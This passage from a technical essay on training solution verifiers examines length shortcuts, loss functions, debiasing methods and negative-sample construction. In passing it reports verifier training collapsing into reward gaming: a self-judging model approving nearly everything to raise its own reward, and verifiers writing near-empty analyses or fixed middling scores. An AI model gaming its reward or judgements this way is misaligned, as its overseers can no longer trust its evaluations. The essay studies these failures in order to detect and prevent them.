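Errors on the training questions can't explain that change, so something else must have favoured structure, perhaps its efficiency. The networks were also learning to predict whole sentences, and structure may have helped with other parts of that task. A verifier trained on one label per candidate gets much less information from each example. If its training data has no exceptions to the simple rule, it could conceivably still switch to checking late in training, but an engineer has little reason to count on that.

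**Exceptions that the verifier can memorise.** This case is closest to ordinary grokking. If the length rule is right on 80% of pairs, a verifier that follows it needs at least 0.72 bits per pair to store the exceptions (the entropy of an 80/20 split). Song and Ye's small transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with fewer than a million parameters could store the exceptions among a million pairs. Most verifiers start from language models with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, so they have ample room, although nobody has shown that the same rate applies to them.

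If the efficiency account holds for verifiers, a larger set of pairs should favour checking, because the verifier has more exceptions to store. The length rule weakens this effect by reducing the storage needed for memorising from one bit per pair to 0.72 bits at *p* = 0.8 and 0.29 at *p* = 0.95. The engineer therefore needs about 1.4 or 3.5 times as many pairs before memorising takes the same total number of bits as it would without the rule. But a network may also keep relying on the simple rule, as those of Shah and colleagues did after apparently memorising most of the exceptions.

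When every training step brings new problems, memorising doesn't help, and exceptions to the length rule keep producing errors. In the two-feature model, suppose again that the weight on checking is the product of three weights that each start at 0.1, that length is right on 80% of pairs, and that training has already fitted the weight on length. The table shows training by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. On an exception, the correct candidate's lead is the weight on checking minus the weight on length.

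| Step | Weight on checking | Correct candidate's lead on exceptions | Exceptions ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | −1.39 | 0% |
| 25,000 | 0.12 | −1.25 | 0% |
| 28,000 | 0.57 | −0.75 | 0% |
| 30,000 | 1.7 | +0.44 | 100% |

Accuracy on exceptions stays at zero for about 29,000 steps and then jumps. This resembles grokking, except that the model has memorised nothing. The three weights slow each other's growth while they are small, and accuracy changes only when checking outweighs length. Every exception in this model has the same lead, so they all change at once, whereas in a real verifier they would change at different times. If length were right on 95% of pairs, reaching a weight of 0.12 would take about 84,000 steps instead of 25,000.

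Preventing memorisation requires new problems as well as new candidate solutions. A verifier trained many times on the same Countdown or word problem can store the problem's final answer and compare each new candidate with it. It would then get many exceptions to the rule right during training but fail on new problems.

### Evidence from verifiers

In the full sequence, the verifier would at first select correct solutions as often as picking the shortest candidate would. After a long plateau, its accuracy would rise, mostly on problems where the shortest candidate is wrong. No published study appears to show this sequence, so it remains a hypothesis.

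Some evidence supports parts of the idea that longer training turns a simple rule into checking. Networks often learn simple cues first, and most of Chou and Hoang's larger networks learned the true rule despite a strong shortcut. Korman's verifier finished ten points above the length rule on Countdown, but its final score can't show whether it followed length earlier in training.

The closest observation in a model that judges solutions is in *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve a mathematics problem and then state, in the same output, whether their own answer was correct. The reward was 1 for a correct answer with a correct verdict, 0.5 for a correct answer with a wrong verdict, 0.25 for a wrong answer that the model judged wrong, and 0 for a wrong answer that it judged correct.

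Early in training, the models nearly always judged their own answers correct, so the reward for verdicts rose only as fast as the reward for answers. When the answers improved more slowly, the reward for verdicts began to rise faster, most clearly in the smallest model. Pan and colleagues conclude that the models had started to recognise their errors.

Pan and colleagues argue that once the answers stopped improving, accepting all of them brought no further gains, so the models had to learn something better. But the models were rewarded for recognising errors from the first step, receiving 0.25 instead of nothing when they identified a wrong answer. They may have just needed longer to learn how to do it. Pan and colleagues also first trained the two smaller models briefly on 5,000 correct solutions, which could itself have taught those models to accept their answers.

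The table compares the final verdict scores with a baseline that always answers "correct" or always answers "incorrect", whichever is right more often on that benchmark. The baseline's accuracy is calculated from the published share of correct answers. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | 1.5B, constant | 1.5B, trained model | 7B, constant | 7B, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.8 | 81.0 | 77.4 | 88.3 |
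| AMC 2023 | 69.4 | 83.1 | 53.1 | 76.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 77.6 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 70.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 95.4 | 91.7 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Minerva | 81.3 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 47.5 |

On MATH500, which resembles the training data, the models clearly learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. On Minerva, always answering "incorrect" would have been right far more often than either model. A constant verdict is useless for choosing between solutions, so a model can score below it and still have some ability to judge. But the small model's average of 79.8% is only 3.7 points above the 76.1% that constant verdicts would average.

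*FABSVer* is therefore evidence that a model can stop following a trivial rule late in training. That rule was to accept everything, though, and Pan and colleagues didn't test whether the model switched to length or some other cue instead.

The opposite happened when the verdicts had no outside label. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, with a checklist of requirements for each prompt. The model wrote responses and judged whether they met each requirement. Its reward was based on those judgements, so it could raise the reward by writing better responses or by becoming more lenient. The model's accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves almost everything.

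Poor judgement at the start doesn't explain the damage. When the original model served as a separate verifier that didn't change during training, accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. In another version, the model kept both roles but also learned from labelled examples and recent responses, judged each requirement eight times, and was penalised for approving responses that had failed. That version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. A verifier that accepts everything can stop doing so with more training if correct labels contradict its approvals, but without such labels, more training can make the problem worse.

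Rewarding correct final answers may not be enough to teach checking either. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained small transformers to solve multiplication and Sudoku problems and judge each of their own steps. Reinforcement learning on the final answers improved accuracy on familiar problems and could make the models check themselves more often. But this training worked mainly through shallow statistical patterns and did not reliably reduce verification errors.

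A sudden rise also doesn't show what caused it. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs for a puzzle it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. After a warm-up that gave partial credit, they rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, because successes were too rare to give the model much to learn from, and then climbed to nearly 100%. A verifier trained on labelled candidates gets a signal from every example, so the same curve would need another explanation.

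### Running and stopping a long training run

Before starting a long run, the engineer can count the exceptions to the rule in the training pairs. If there are hardly any, changing the data is a better use of computing time. If there are some, the engineer needs a fixed test set of mixed prompts from problems that never appear in training, including a few hundred on which the shortest candidate is wrong. With 200 such problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small changes between checkpoints mean little.

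The next table shows what to record at each checkpoint and how to interpret the results. The verifier ranks an exception correctly if it prefers the longer candidate.

| Measurement | Still following length | Exceptions memorised | Moving to checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection accuracy on unseen problems | Equal to picking the shortest | About equal to picking the shortest | Rises above it |
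| Accuracy on training exceptions | Near 0% | Near 100% | High or rising |
| Accuracy on unseen exceptions | Near 0% | Near 0% | Rises |
| Correct candidate's lead on unseen exceptions | Negative and flat | Negative and flat | Rises before accuracy does |
| Score after padding a correct solution | Falls | Falls | Changes less and less |
| Score after an error of equal length | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Falls more and more |

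The lead on unseen exceptions gives the earliest direct sign of checking, because it can rise while accuracy is still zero. The last two rows help distinguish checking from a new shortcut. A verifier that switches from judging by length to judging by both length and writing style will also get more exceptions right, but it will still miss an error that changes neither. For a verifier that gives verdicts, the share of candidates it accepts is also worth logging, because it would reveal a collapse like the one Dash and colleagues describe.

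Measurements of a network's internal structure are less dependable as early signs of generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra measured how periodic the hidden units of their simpler network had become, which needs no labels. This measure rose before the network generalised, but it also rose in every network that never generalised. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports a signal that often precedes the rise in test accuracy, but it appears less far ahead on modular multiplication than on addition and fails in some settings. Testing on labelled exceptions to the rule measures the wanted behaviour directly, and a verifier's developer already has the labels.

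It is safer to continue training after accuracy rises, until the results on unseen exceptions and edited solutions have settled. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the internal representation of networks trained on modular arithmetic kept changing for 10,000 steps or more after they had generalised. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) documents a substantial drop in test accuracy long after grokking, so it is also safer to keep every checkpoint and choose the best one afterwards. The final evaluation needs a separate set of problems, because the best of many checkpoints will have scored well partly by luck.

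How long to wait for checking to appear is a matter of judgement. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers generalised after at least 26 to 84 times as many steps as they needed to fit their training data. For a verifier that fits its training exceptions after 2,000 steps, the same ratios would mean 52,000 to 168,000 steps, but nobody knows whether they apply to verifiers. If the schedule has already brought the learning rate close to zero, a flat curve is little evidence of what longer training could do.

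A practical rule is to continue training only while the lead on unseen exceptions is rising by more than the variation between checkpoints. The run should stop if the lead stays flat while the number of steps doubles, at a learning rate that still changes the weights. If there is enough compute, a second run with a different random seed is more useful than extending the first one further, because the delay varies so much between runs.

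If the verifier is accurate on the exceptions it was trained on but not on unseen ones, the training set needs new problems. If it is inaccurate on both, the training set needs a larger share of exceptions, which should also shorten the slow start.

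## Choosing the training objective and what the verifier sees

One way to train a verifier to check solutions is to include examples where the simple rule fails. An engineer can also change the loss function, which determines the candidates that training compares, or the input, which determines the cues that the verifier can use. Either change can remove some cues, but none of the usual loss functions alone removes length as a cue.

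### Four loss functions and one length cue

Let *s* be the verifier's score for a candidate, and let σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)) turn that score into a probability. Four losses cover most of what engineers use:

- Pointwise cross-entropy takes one candidate at a time. It is −ln σ(*s*) if the candidate is correct and −ln(1 − σ(*s*)) if it is incorrect.
- The pairwise logistic loss, familiar from the two-feature model, takes a correct and an incorrect candidate for the same problem, with scores *s*₊ and *s*₋. It is −ln σ(*s*₊ − *s*₋).
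- A listwise loss takes all the candidates for a problem. Candidate *i* gets the share *P*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ), and the loss is −Σᵢ *T*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ. The targets *T*ᵢ divide 1 equally among the correct candidates and are zero for the others. *MagicSelector* (2026) uses a loss of this form to train a model that ranks software tools for an AI agent.
- A contrastive margin loss compares the average score of the correct candidates with that of the incorrect ones. It is max(*m* − gap, 0), so it reaches zero once the gap between the averages is at least the chosen margin *m*.

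The Countdown puzzle from the first section shows how length affects these losses. Its correct candidates, A and B, have two and three operations, and its incorrect ones, C and D, have four and six. Suppose a harder puzzle with more numbers adds three operations to every candidate, so the correct ones have five and six and the incorrect ones have seven and nine. The next table gives the average loss of a verifier whose score falls linearly with the number of operations, after training has found the best slope.

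| Loss | Before training | After fitting length | With perfect checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.485 | 0 |
| Pairwise logistic | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Listwise | 1.386 | 0.919 | 0.693 |
| Contrastive margin, *m* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A verifier that prefers shorter solutions cannot lower its pairwise or margin loss by learning to check them, because every correct candidate is shorter than every incorrect one for the same puzzle.

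The pointwise loss stays higher because it applies one scale to both puzzles, and C is wrong with four operations while a candidate for the harder puzzle is right with six. If a language model learns that the harder puzzle takes about three more operations, it can separate the right candidates from the wrong ones among all eight by their length relative to the puzzle. The pointwise loss can then also fall to zero without the model checking any solution.

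Another reason the listwise loss stays higher is that its target gives A and B half each, while the length-based score gives A 0.64 and B only 0.25. The loss therefore penalizes the length rule when two correct candidates differ in length, even if the data contains no exceptions to the rule. This penalty discourages the rule only weakly, though, because a network can replace the steady change in score with length by a sharp cut-off that treats A and B alike.

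### What comparison within a problem removes

Training a verifier to compare candidates for the same problem removes the benefit of any cue that the candidates share, such as the problem's difficulty. Suppose 90% of candidates are correct for half of the problems and 10% for the other half. A verifier that recognises only which problems are hard can lower its pointwise loss from 0.693 to 0.325, yet it still picks at random among the candidates for any one problem. Its pairwise loss doesn't fall, because that loss depends on the difference between two candidates' scores, and difficulty changes both scores by the same amount.

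*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares training on numerical rewards with training on the differences between them, using squared-error losses. It writes the reward for a response as *f* + *b*, where *b* is any function of the prompt alone and *f* can also depend on the response. Training on reward differences between responses to the same prompt eliminates *b* and the error it would cause. Length varies between responses, so its effect is part of *f* and remains after the subtraction. The paper also shows that, for linear models, training on differences can give noisier estimates than training on the rewards themselves, which can outweigh the benefit when *b* causes little error.

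A pairwise loss also does not determine the overall level of the scores for each problem. The same score could mean a sound solution to one problem and the least bad attempt at another, which matters when a system accepts everything above a threshold. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes pairwise models as better suited to ranking and pointwise models as better for tasks that need an independent score for each candidate.

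Training process reward models on comparisons can also counteract an imbalance in the labels. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of the labelled steps in PRM800K, the dataset of Lightman and colleagues, are correct, although only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. It argues that pointwise training on such data makes models too likely to judge a step correct. One 7-billion-parameter model recognised 95% of correct steps on a benchmark but only 31% of incorrect ones.

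Agrawal and colleagues instead trained on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. Their model accepted 47.1% of incorrect steps, compared with 69.3% for the earlier model. Their method also added harder incorrect steps and introduced difficult pairs gradually, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the new loss. The loss also doesn't prevent the right and wrong steps in a pair from differing in length.

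### The contrastive term in Korman's verifier

Korman's verifier takes a problem *P* and an answer *A* and assigns a probability *q* to the reasoning *C* between them. Korman first trained it the way language models are usually trained, by raising the probability of reasoning that had ended in correct answers. The trained verifier tended to ignore the answer it was given, and some of the reasoning it wrote led to a wrong answer. A verifier with this fault would mostly measure how typical the reasoning is for the problem.

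Korman suggests that the fault occurs because the reasoning is so much longer than the answer. Most words in a chain of reasoning are probably easy to predict from the problem and the preceding words, so the answer rarely helps lower the loss.

To correct this, Korman added a contrastive margin term. The generator writes 32 candidates per problem, and the term uses only mixed prompts. With ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ as the average log-probabilities per token that the verifier gives to the correct and incorrect candidates, the full loss is

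−ln *q*(*C* | *P*, *A*) + λ · max(*m* − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋), 0), with *m* = 1 and λ = 1.

The left-hand term uses only correct candidates, while the margin term also uses incorrect ones. A margin of 1 is strict, since tokens in correct reasoning must be about 2.7 times as probable, on a geometric average, as tokens in incorrect reasoning.

The finished model uses the answer to some extent. On Countdown problems that the generator solved at most a quarter of the time, the generator was right 9% of the time by itself and 45% when it continued from reasoning the model had written while shown the correct answer. The corresponding figures for GSM8K were 7% and 15%. Korman attributes part of the difference between the two datasets to the form of their answers, since a Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression and a GSM8K answer is a single number.

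Korman gives no measurements for a model trained without the contrastive term and no results for other values of *m* or λ. The verifier's high selection accuracy on Countdown is therefore evidence for the whole training recipe, and doesn't show how much the contrastive term contributed.

The term could also have taught the verifier a surface cue, because Korman didn't match correct and incorrect candidates for length. The verifier could reach the margin without using the answer, by giving low probabilities to phrases that restart a failed search. A stricter contrast would pair candidates that have the same reasoning but different answers, so that only the answer could produce the gap.

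### Correcting for length directly

Some methods aim at length itself. *CoLD* corrects the preference for longer steps in process reward models, so anyone adapting the method to a verifier that prefers short solutions would have to reverse its penalty. The corrected score of a step is

*r*\* = *r* · σ(*b*) − *c* · σ(*b*) − *α*ℓ.

Here *r* is the reward model's own score, between 0 and 1, and ℓ is the number of tokens in the step. A second network, the bias estimator, produces *b*, which is meant to capture length and wordy style. Its input has random noise added to discourage the network from relying on meaning. The constants *c* and *α* set the strength of the correction. Since the formula equals (*r* − *c*) · σ(*b*) − *α*ℓ, a higher estimate of bias lowers the score only when *r* is below *c*.

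In the full version, both networks train together. The loss includes cross-entropy on the correctness labels, a penalty on the squared correlation between *r* and length, and a bonus for the squared correlation between *b* and length. Training therefore pushes the length-related part of the score out of the reward model and into the estimator.

The table shows how each part affected the choice among 16 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. MATH500 and GSM-Plus are sets of math problems. Accuracy is a percentage of all problems, and length is the average number of tokens.

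| Version | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 length | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 44.8 | 556 | 71.0 | 325 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8 | 495 | 71.5 | 300 |
| Bias estimator only | 44.8 | 525 | 71.5 | 304 |
| Penalty and estimator, trained separately | 48.0 | 370 | 72.1 | 259 |
| Joint training without the penalty | 48.2 | 495 | 73.2 | 237 |
| Full method | 49.2 | 313 | 73.8 | 203 |

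(For the penalty alone on MATH500, *CoLD* gives 44.8 in one table and 43.2 in another. Its published average over both datasets fits 44.8.)

The full method gained 4.4 points on MATH500 while choosing much shorter solutions. Shorter solutions are more often correct, so some of the gain could come from a new preference for brevity, and the main comparison doesn't include a baseline that picks the shortest candidate. The ablation gives some evidence that brevity isn't the whole explanation, because joint training without the penalty chose solutions of the same average length on MATH500 as the penalty alone but was correct 3.4 points more often. With two weaker generators, the full method gained only 0.2 and 1.0 points on MATH500.

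Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a short and a long correct answer to each of many questions.
2. Record the model's last-layer activations at the end of every answer.
3. Subtract the average activation for short answers from the average for long ones, and scale the result to unit length. This gives a direction *p*.
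4. When scoring a new answer with activation *h*, replace *h* with *h* − (*p*ᵀ*h*)*p*, which has no component along *p*.

If the scoring head is linear, the last step subtracts exactly the part of the score that comes from this direction. Both groups contain only correct answers, so the direction shouldn't mix length with correctness.

The correction nearly removed the link between score and length within GSM8K problems. It lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, well within the five-point loss that Fein and colleagues had set as acceptable. They also found that smaller or differently trained reward models can encode the same bias in several directions, so removing one direction leaves part of the bias.

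Removing the length direction doesn't teach a verifier to check solutions. A verifier that relied on length alone would choose almost at random after a complete correction. The correction therefore also helps diagnose the verifier, because the remaining accuracy comes from something other than the removed direction.

### When removing length makes selection worse

Length often helps predict which solution is correct, so removing it can lower accuracy. Suppose the shorter candidate is correct in 80% of pairs, and a verifier's reading of the steps is right in 70%, independently of length. The two cues disagree in 38% of pairs, with length right in 24% of all pairs and the reading right in 14%. If both cues are yes-or-no judgements, the best policy is to follow length whenever they disagree, which gives 80% accuracy. Forcing the verifier to ignore length lowers that to 70%.

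The ranking reverses with a generator whose correct and incorrect solutions are equally long. The verifier that follows length falls to 50%, while the one that reads the steps stays at 70%. The correction is worth making if the generator is likely to change, or if the verifier's scores will be used as rewards that would train a generator to write shorter solutions. If the verifier only selects among solutions from one fixed generator, the correction may just discard useful evidence.

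A better target than removing every correlation with length is for length to make no difference among candidates with the same label, such as A and B in the Countdown example. A perfect checker that scored A and B at 1 and C and D at 0 would still have a correlation of −0.85 between its scores and the number of operations. A penalty like the one in *CoLD* would count against this checker, and only the correctness labels would counteract it. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested miss the better target because they penalise correct solutions for being long.

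### Verifiers that write out their judgement

Training a generative verifier with reinforcement learning can also make the length of its own judgements a problem. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to judge mathematical proofs. Each model writes an analysis and a verdict, and its reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label.

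Early in training, the verifiers accepted proofs too readily. Their acceptances were also much shorter than their rejections, because a rejection has to locate a flaw. The training data encouraged over-acceptance. The published breakdown adds up to 13,901 correct proofs out of 20,904, so a verifier that accepted everything would receive the reward about two-thirds of the time.

The training method can strengthen the habit through the weight it gives each token. For every proof, the verifier writes a group of *G* judgements, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. GRPO, a common method, weights each token by 1/(*G* × the length of its judgement), so all judgements have equal total weight and each token in a short one counts for more. A later method, DAPO, weights every token by 1/(the total length of the group), so long judgements have more total weight. Yang and colleagues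 combine 60% of the GRPO weight with 40% of the DAPO weight. In a made-up group with one acceptance of 100 tokens and one rejection of 900, the acceptance gets 50% of the total weight under GRPO, 10% under DAPO and 34% under the mix.

| Weighting | Total weight of the acceptance | Total weight of the rejection | Weight of an acceptance token relative to a rejection token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9 |
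| DAPO | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.66 | 4.6 |

If the proof is correct, GRPO strongly reinforces each token of the short acceptance and only weakly penalizes each token of the long rejection. On a flawed proof, the same weighting penalizes a short acceptance just as strongly, so the drift towards acceptance probably also depends on correct proofs being twice as common as flawed ones.

In the training runs of Yang and colleagues, the GRPO weighting led to very short or nearly empty analyses, even though the reward still looked good. The DAPO weighting led to increasingly long ones. The mixed weighting avoided both problems, although this comparison covers reward and output length, not accuracy on test proofs. Judgements that a second language model flagged for garbled or repetitive reasoning received no reward. These made up 0.6% to 2.0% of the outputs in one sampled stretch of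 training.

With the complete recipe, the 8-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs rose from 71.6% to 76.8%. It was still lenient after training, rejecting about 57% of the flawed proofs, up from about 44% before (calculated from its results for each type of error).

A verifier can also learn to give every solution the same middling score. *V1* (2026) trained a model to give each solution a score *v* between 0 and 1, with a label *y* of 0 or 1. If the reward is 1 − |*v* − *y*|, a score of 0.5 gets half the maximum reward on every solution, and training tended to collapse to that score. *V1* therefore gave no reward unless *v* was within 0.2 of the label. This stops the verifier from settling on 0.5, but it also means that an intermediate score gets no reward even when there is good reason to be unsure.

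*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* trains the verifier to match a teacher's written feedback as well as its verdict. The teacher is a copy of the same model that sees a reference solution next to the candidate, which makes errors easier to find. The verifier sees only the problem and the candidate. Length might predict that a solution is wrong, but it can't predict which step the feedback should identify.

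The paper tested the verifier's feedback in a loop where a generator revises its solutions for up to 20 rounds. On hard mathematics problems, the generator ended with 27.4% correct, compared with 20.6% when an untrained model of the same size gave the feedback. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone helped only marginally. The paper didn't test whether the verifier had become less dependent on length.

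### Restricting what the verifier reads

Removing a cue from the input is more direct than discouraging the verifier from using it. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) removes a cue from the input of models that follow a logic solver. The solver works on 3-SAT, the task of setting variables to true or false so that many three-part conditions all hold. It tries a value, works out the consequences and exposes any contradiction. A small transformer then decides whether to continue or go back.

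The right decision depends only on the current state of the search, but an ordinary transformer also reads every earlier step. Phua and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with an otherwise identical one whose mask let it read only the problem and the current state. Both learned from the same 5,000 solver records. The table shows how well each recognised contradictions in 1,314 test states, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

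| Model | Earlier steps present | Earlier steps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole history | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Reads only the current state | 0.904 | 0.904 |

A model that reads the history would do better on an ordinary test, where the history is present. It loses this advantage when the history is removed, much as a verifier that relies on length loses accuracy with a new generator. When Phua and colleagues gave this model the same state with two different histories, it chose the same action only 71% of the time.

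The difference was larger when the models had to solve whole problems. With the history removed, the model that had learned to use it solved 4.8%, and the masked model solved 93.4%. Solving also involves choosing which variable to try next, so verification accounts for only part of that gap. An ordinary transformer trained on 100,000 single states solved 93.0%, so withholding the history seems to matter more than how it is withheld.

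Less direct methods failed. Randomly dropping half of the earlier steps during training left recognition at 0.735 when the history was removed. Phua and colleagues also added a contrastive term to encourage the same prediction whatever the history. The model's predictions became almost independent of history, but only because it almost always chose to continue. It missed every contradiction at the usual threshold. The masked model was also an unreliable checker, missing 54% of contradictions at the same threshold.

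Restricting the input works only if what remains contains everything needed for the decision. The solver provides a summary that meets this condition, with the current value of each variable and any contradiction it has found. When Phua and colleagues removed the variable values from that summary, the share of problems the masked models solved fell from over 60% to about 13%.

For a Countdown verifier, the summary could be the problem and the final expression, without abandoned attempts. Candidate D would then be as short as B, and the length of the expression would not show how long the generator searched. A word problem or a proof has no equally obvious summary, because the verifier has to check the steps themselves. Phua and colleagues tested solver records, not written solutions, so whether a summary would improve best-of-N selection is an open question.

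The last table compares these choices. All of them also depend on which incorrect candidates the training data contain.

| Choice | What it removes | What it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise or listwise loss | Cues that all candidates for a problem share, such as difficulty | Differences in length between candidates | Certain for shared cues, by algebra; mixed for accuracy |
| Contrastive term in Korman's verifier | Neglect of the answer, at least in part | Length, and phrases typical of failed searches | Weak, with no results for training without the term |
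| *CoLD* | Much of the preference for longer steps | Other surface cues, and possibly a new preference for short solutions | Moderate, with ablations but no shortest-candidate baseline in the main comparison |
| Removing a length direction, by Fein and colleagues | Most of the link between score and length within a problem | Cues in other directions, and any lack of checking | Good for the link with length, across five models; small effect on accuracy |
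| Mixed token weighting, by Yang and colleagues | Drift towards very short or very long judgements | Some readiness to accept flawed proofs | Moderate, from training curves for reward and output length |
| Learning from a teacher that sees a reference solution | Reliance on the verdict as the only training signal | Unknown for length | Good for revising solutions; none for length |
| Reading only the current state | All influence of the earlier search | Cues within the state, and many missed contradictions | Strong for solver records; untested on written solutions |

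## Choosing the wrong solutions to train on

A verifier learns whatever separates the correct solutions from the wrong ones in its training data, and part of that difference comes from how the wrong ones were collected. The clearest case comes from formal proofs. *LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) presents a program that shortens proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. Wherever a single command finishes part of a proof, the program takes the commands shorter than it from a fixed list of 15 and tries them in order until one works. The command that works becomes the positive example, and the ones that failed before it become the negatives.

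Bourigault trained a ranker on 54,375 pairs of this kind and tested it on 718 held-out groups. It picked the working command every time, but so did the rule "take the candidate tried last", because the search stopped at its first success. The ranker didn't need to see the order of the attempts, because the menu never changes and it could score each command by its usual place there without using any information about what the proof required.

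To remove this cue, Bourigault had the program try all 15 commands at each place and store every outcome, which took 1.1 to 1.3 times as long. The right choice was now the shortest working command that the program's style rules allowed. Bourigault trained a new ranker on these complete records and tested it at 2,388 held-out places.

| Method | Correct, first-success groups (%) | Correct, complete menus (%) |
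|---|---|---|
| Last in the menu order | 100 | 0 |
| Random choice | 21.8 | 8.2 |
| Best language model without this training | 34.6 | 36.9 |
| Trained ranker that can't see the goal | not reported | 51.0 |
| Trained ranker | 100 | 70.1 |

The complete menus contain more candidates and have a different target, so the fall from 100% to 70.1% doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributed. The ranker that couldn't see the goal (the statement left to prove) still chose correctly 51.0% of the time, so only about 19 points of the 70.1% clearly depend on reading the goal.

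An engineer could create the same cue by sampling solutions to a problem until one is correct and keeping the failures as negatives. This would happen if something visible in the text changed with the number of attempts, for example because the sampling temperature rose after each failure. Sampling a fixed number of solutions per problem avoids this.

### A procedure for building the training set

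Every source of wrong solutions can introduce its own cue, so combining several sources is safer. The table lists five steps, the cue each one removes, and the cue it may add.

| Step | Cue it removes | Cue it may add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample from several generators | The habits of a single generator | Each generator's style, if some are right more often than others |
| 2. Pair correct solutions with wrong ones of the same length | Length | Kinds of error that occur mainly in short failures |
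| 3. Add short wrong and long correct solutions | "The shorter one is correct" | Signs of cutting or padding, or a preference for long solutions |
| 4. Change one step of a correct solution | Most surface differences | Traces of the editing model, or numbers that no longer fit together |
| 5. Add wrong solutions that the current verifier scores highly | Whatever cue the verifier is using now | Correct solutions with a wrong label |

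**Several generators.** Suppose one generator is right 80% of the time and another 20%. A verifier can then label 80% of the solutions correctly just by recognising each generator's style. Comparing solutions only with others from the same generator prevents this. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) does this in its data for code verifiers. The solutions come from many models, but each comparison uses solutions from only one model.

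Length needs balancing within each generator too. If the shorter solution is correct in 90% of one generator's pairs and 10% of another's, a verifier that can tell the generators apart can use length to get 90% of the pairs right, even though length looks useless in the combined data.

In Countdown, failed searches tend to be long, so a wrong solution as short as a correct one usually has a different error, such as using a number twice. If the training set contained only pairs matched by length, the verifier would rarely be trained on solutions that simply miss the target. The set should therefore include some unmatched pairs.

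Sampling many solutions per problem will produce some short wrong solutions and some long correct ones. If there are too few, the engineer can make more by editing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a similar method for reward models, in which the rejected answer is rewritten to have the feature the model wrongly likes, and the resulting pairs of answers are mixed with ordinary pairs. Fine-tuning on the mix substantially reduced the models' reliance on all five features tested.

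For a verifier that scores short solutions higher, the equivalent is a shortened wrong solution. Cutting off the end works poorly because the verifier can easily detect a missing answer without checking the solution. Deleting an abandoned attempt, such as the first one in candidate D, works better. Some wrong solutions should be padded as well as correct ones, or the padding will reveal the label.

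### Changing one step of a correct solution

An edited solution can match the original in length, wording and layout, but a careless edit leaves later steps that no longer follow from the altered one. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid this for logic problems in five steps:

1. A program builds a correct chain of reasoning, and a theorem prover confirms each step.
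2. The program makes one intermediate step wrong in a way that suits the rule used there, for example by applying the rule backwards.
3. It recalculates all the later steps from the altered conclusion.
4. For most types of error, the prover tests whether the altered conclusion follows from the earlier steps after all, and the program discards the example if it does.
5. The correct and the altered chain are put into ordinary language with the same names and background.

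Applying this method to the first step of Countdown candidate A could give 10 + 5 = 16; 16 × 3 = 48. The arithmetic after the error is correct, but the result misses the target of 45, so a verifier could reject the solution by reading only the last number. The training set therefore also needs solutions with errors that still end at the target, such as 10 + 6 = 16; 16 × 3 = 45.

Chi and Wang trained two models on their chains and used them to choose among eight solutions to each logic problem. Training raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 0.528 to 0.591 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.567 to 0.615 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best comparison models, adapted with other data, reached 0.575 and 0.610. Chi and Wang didn't compare edited errors with sampled ones under otherwise equal conditions, so the results support the method as a whole but don't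 show that the careful editing caused the improvement. They also note that their templates may miss many of the errors that language models make.

Outside formal logic, a language model usually has to write the errors. For *VersaPRM* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced 73,829 wrong steps by rewriting one step in each of many correct solutions. Each prompt offered it two of five error types, such as a false assumption or a contradiction of an earlier step, so that it wouldn't always use the same one. The paper reports a benefit only in subjects far from mathematics, in tests that used the process reward model's scores to weight a vote among solutions.

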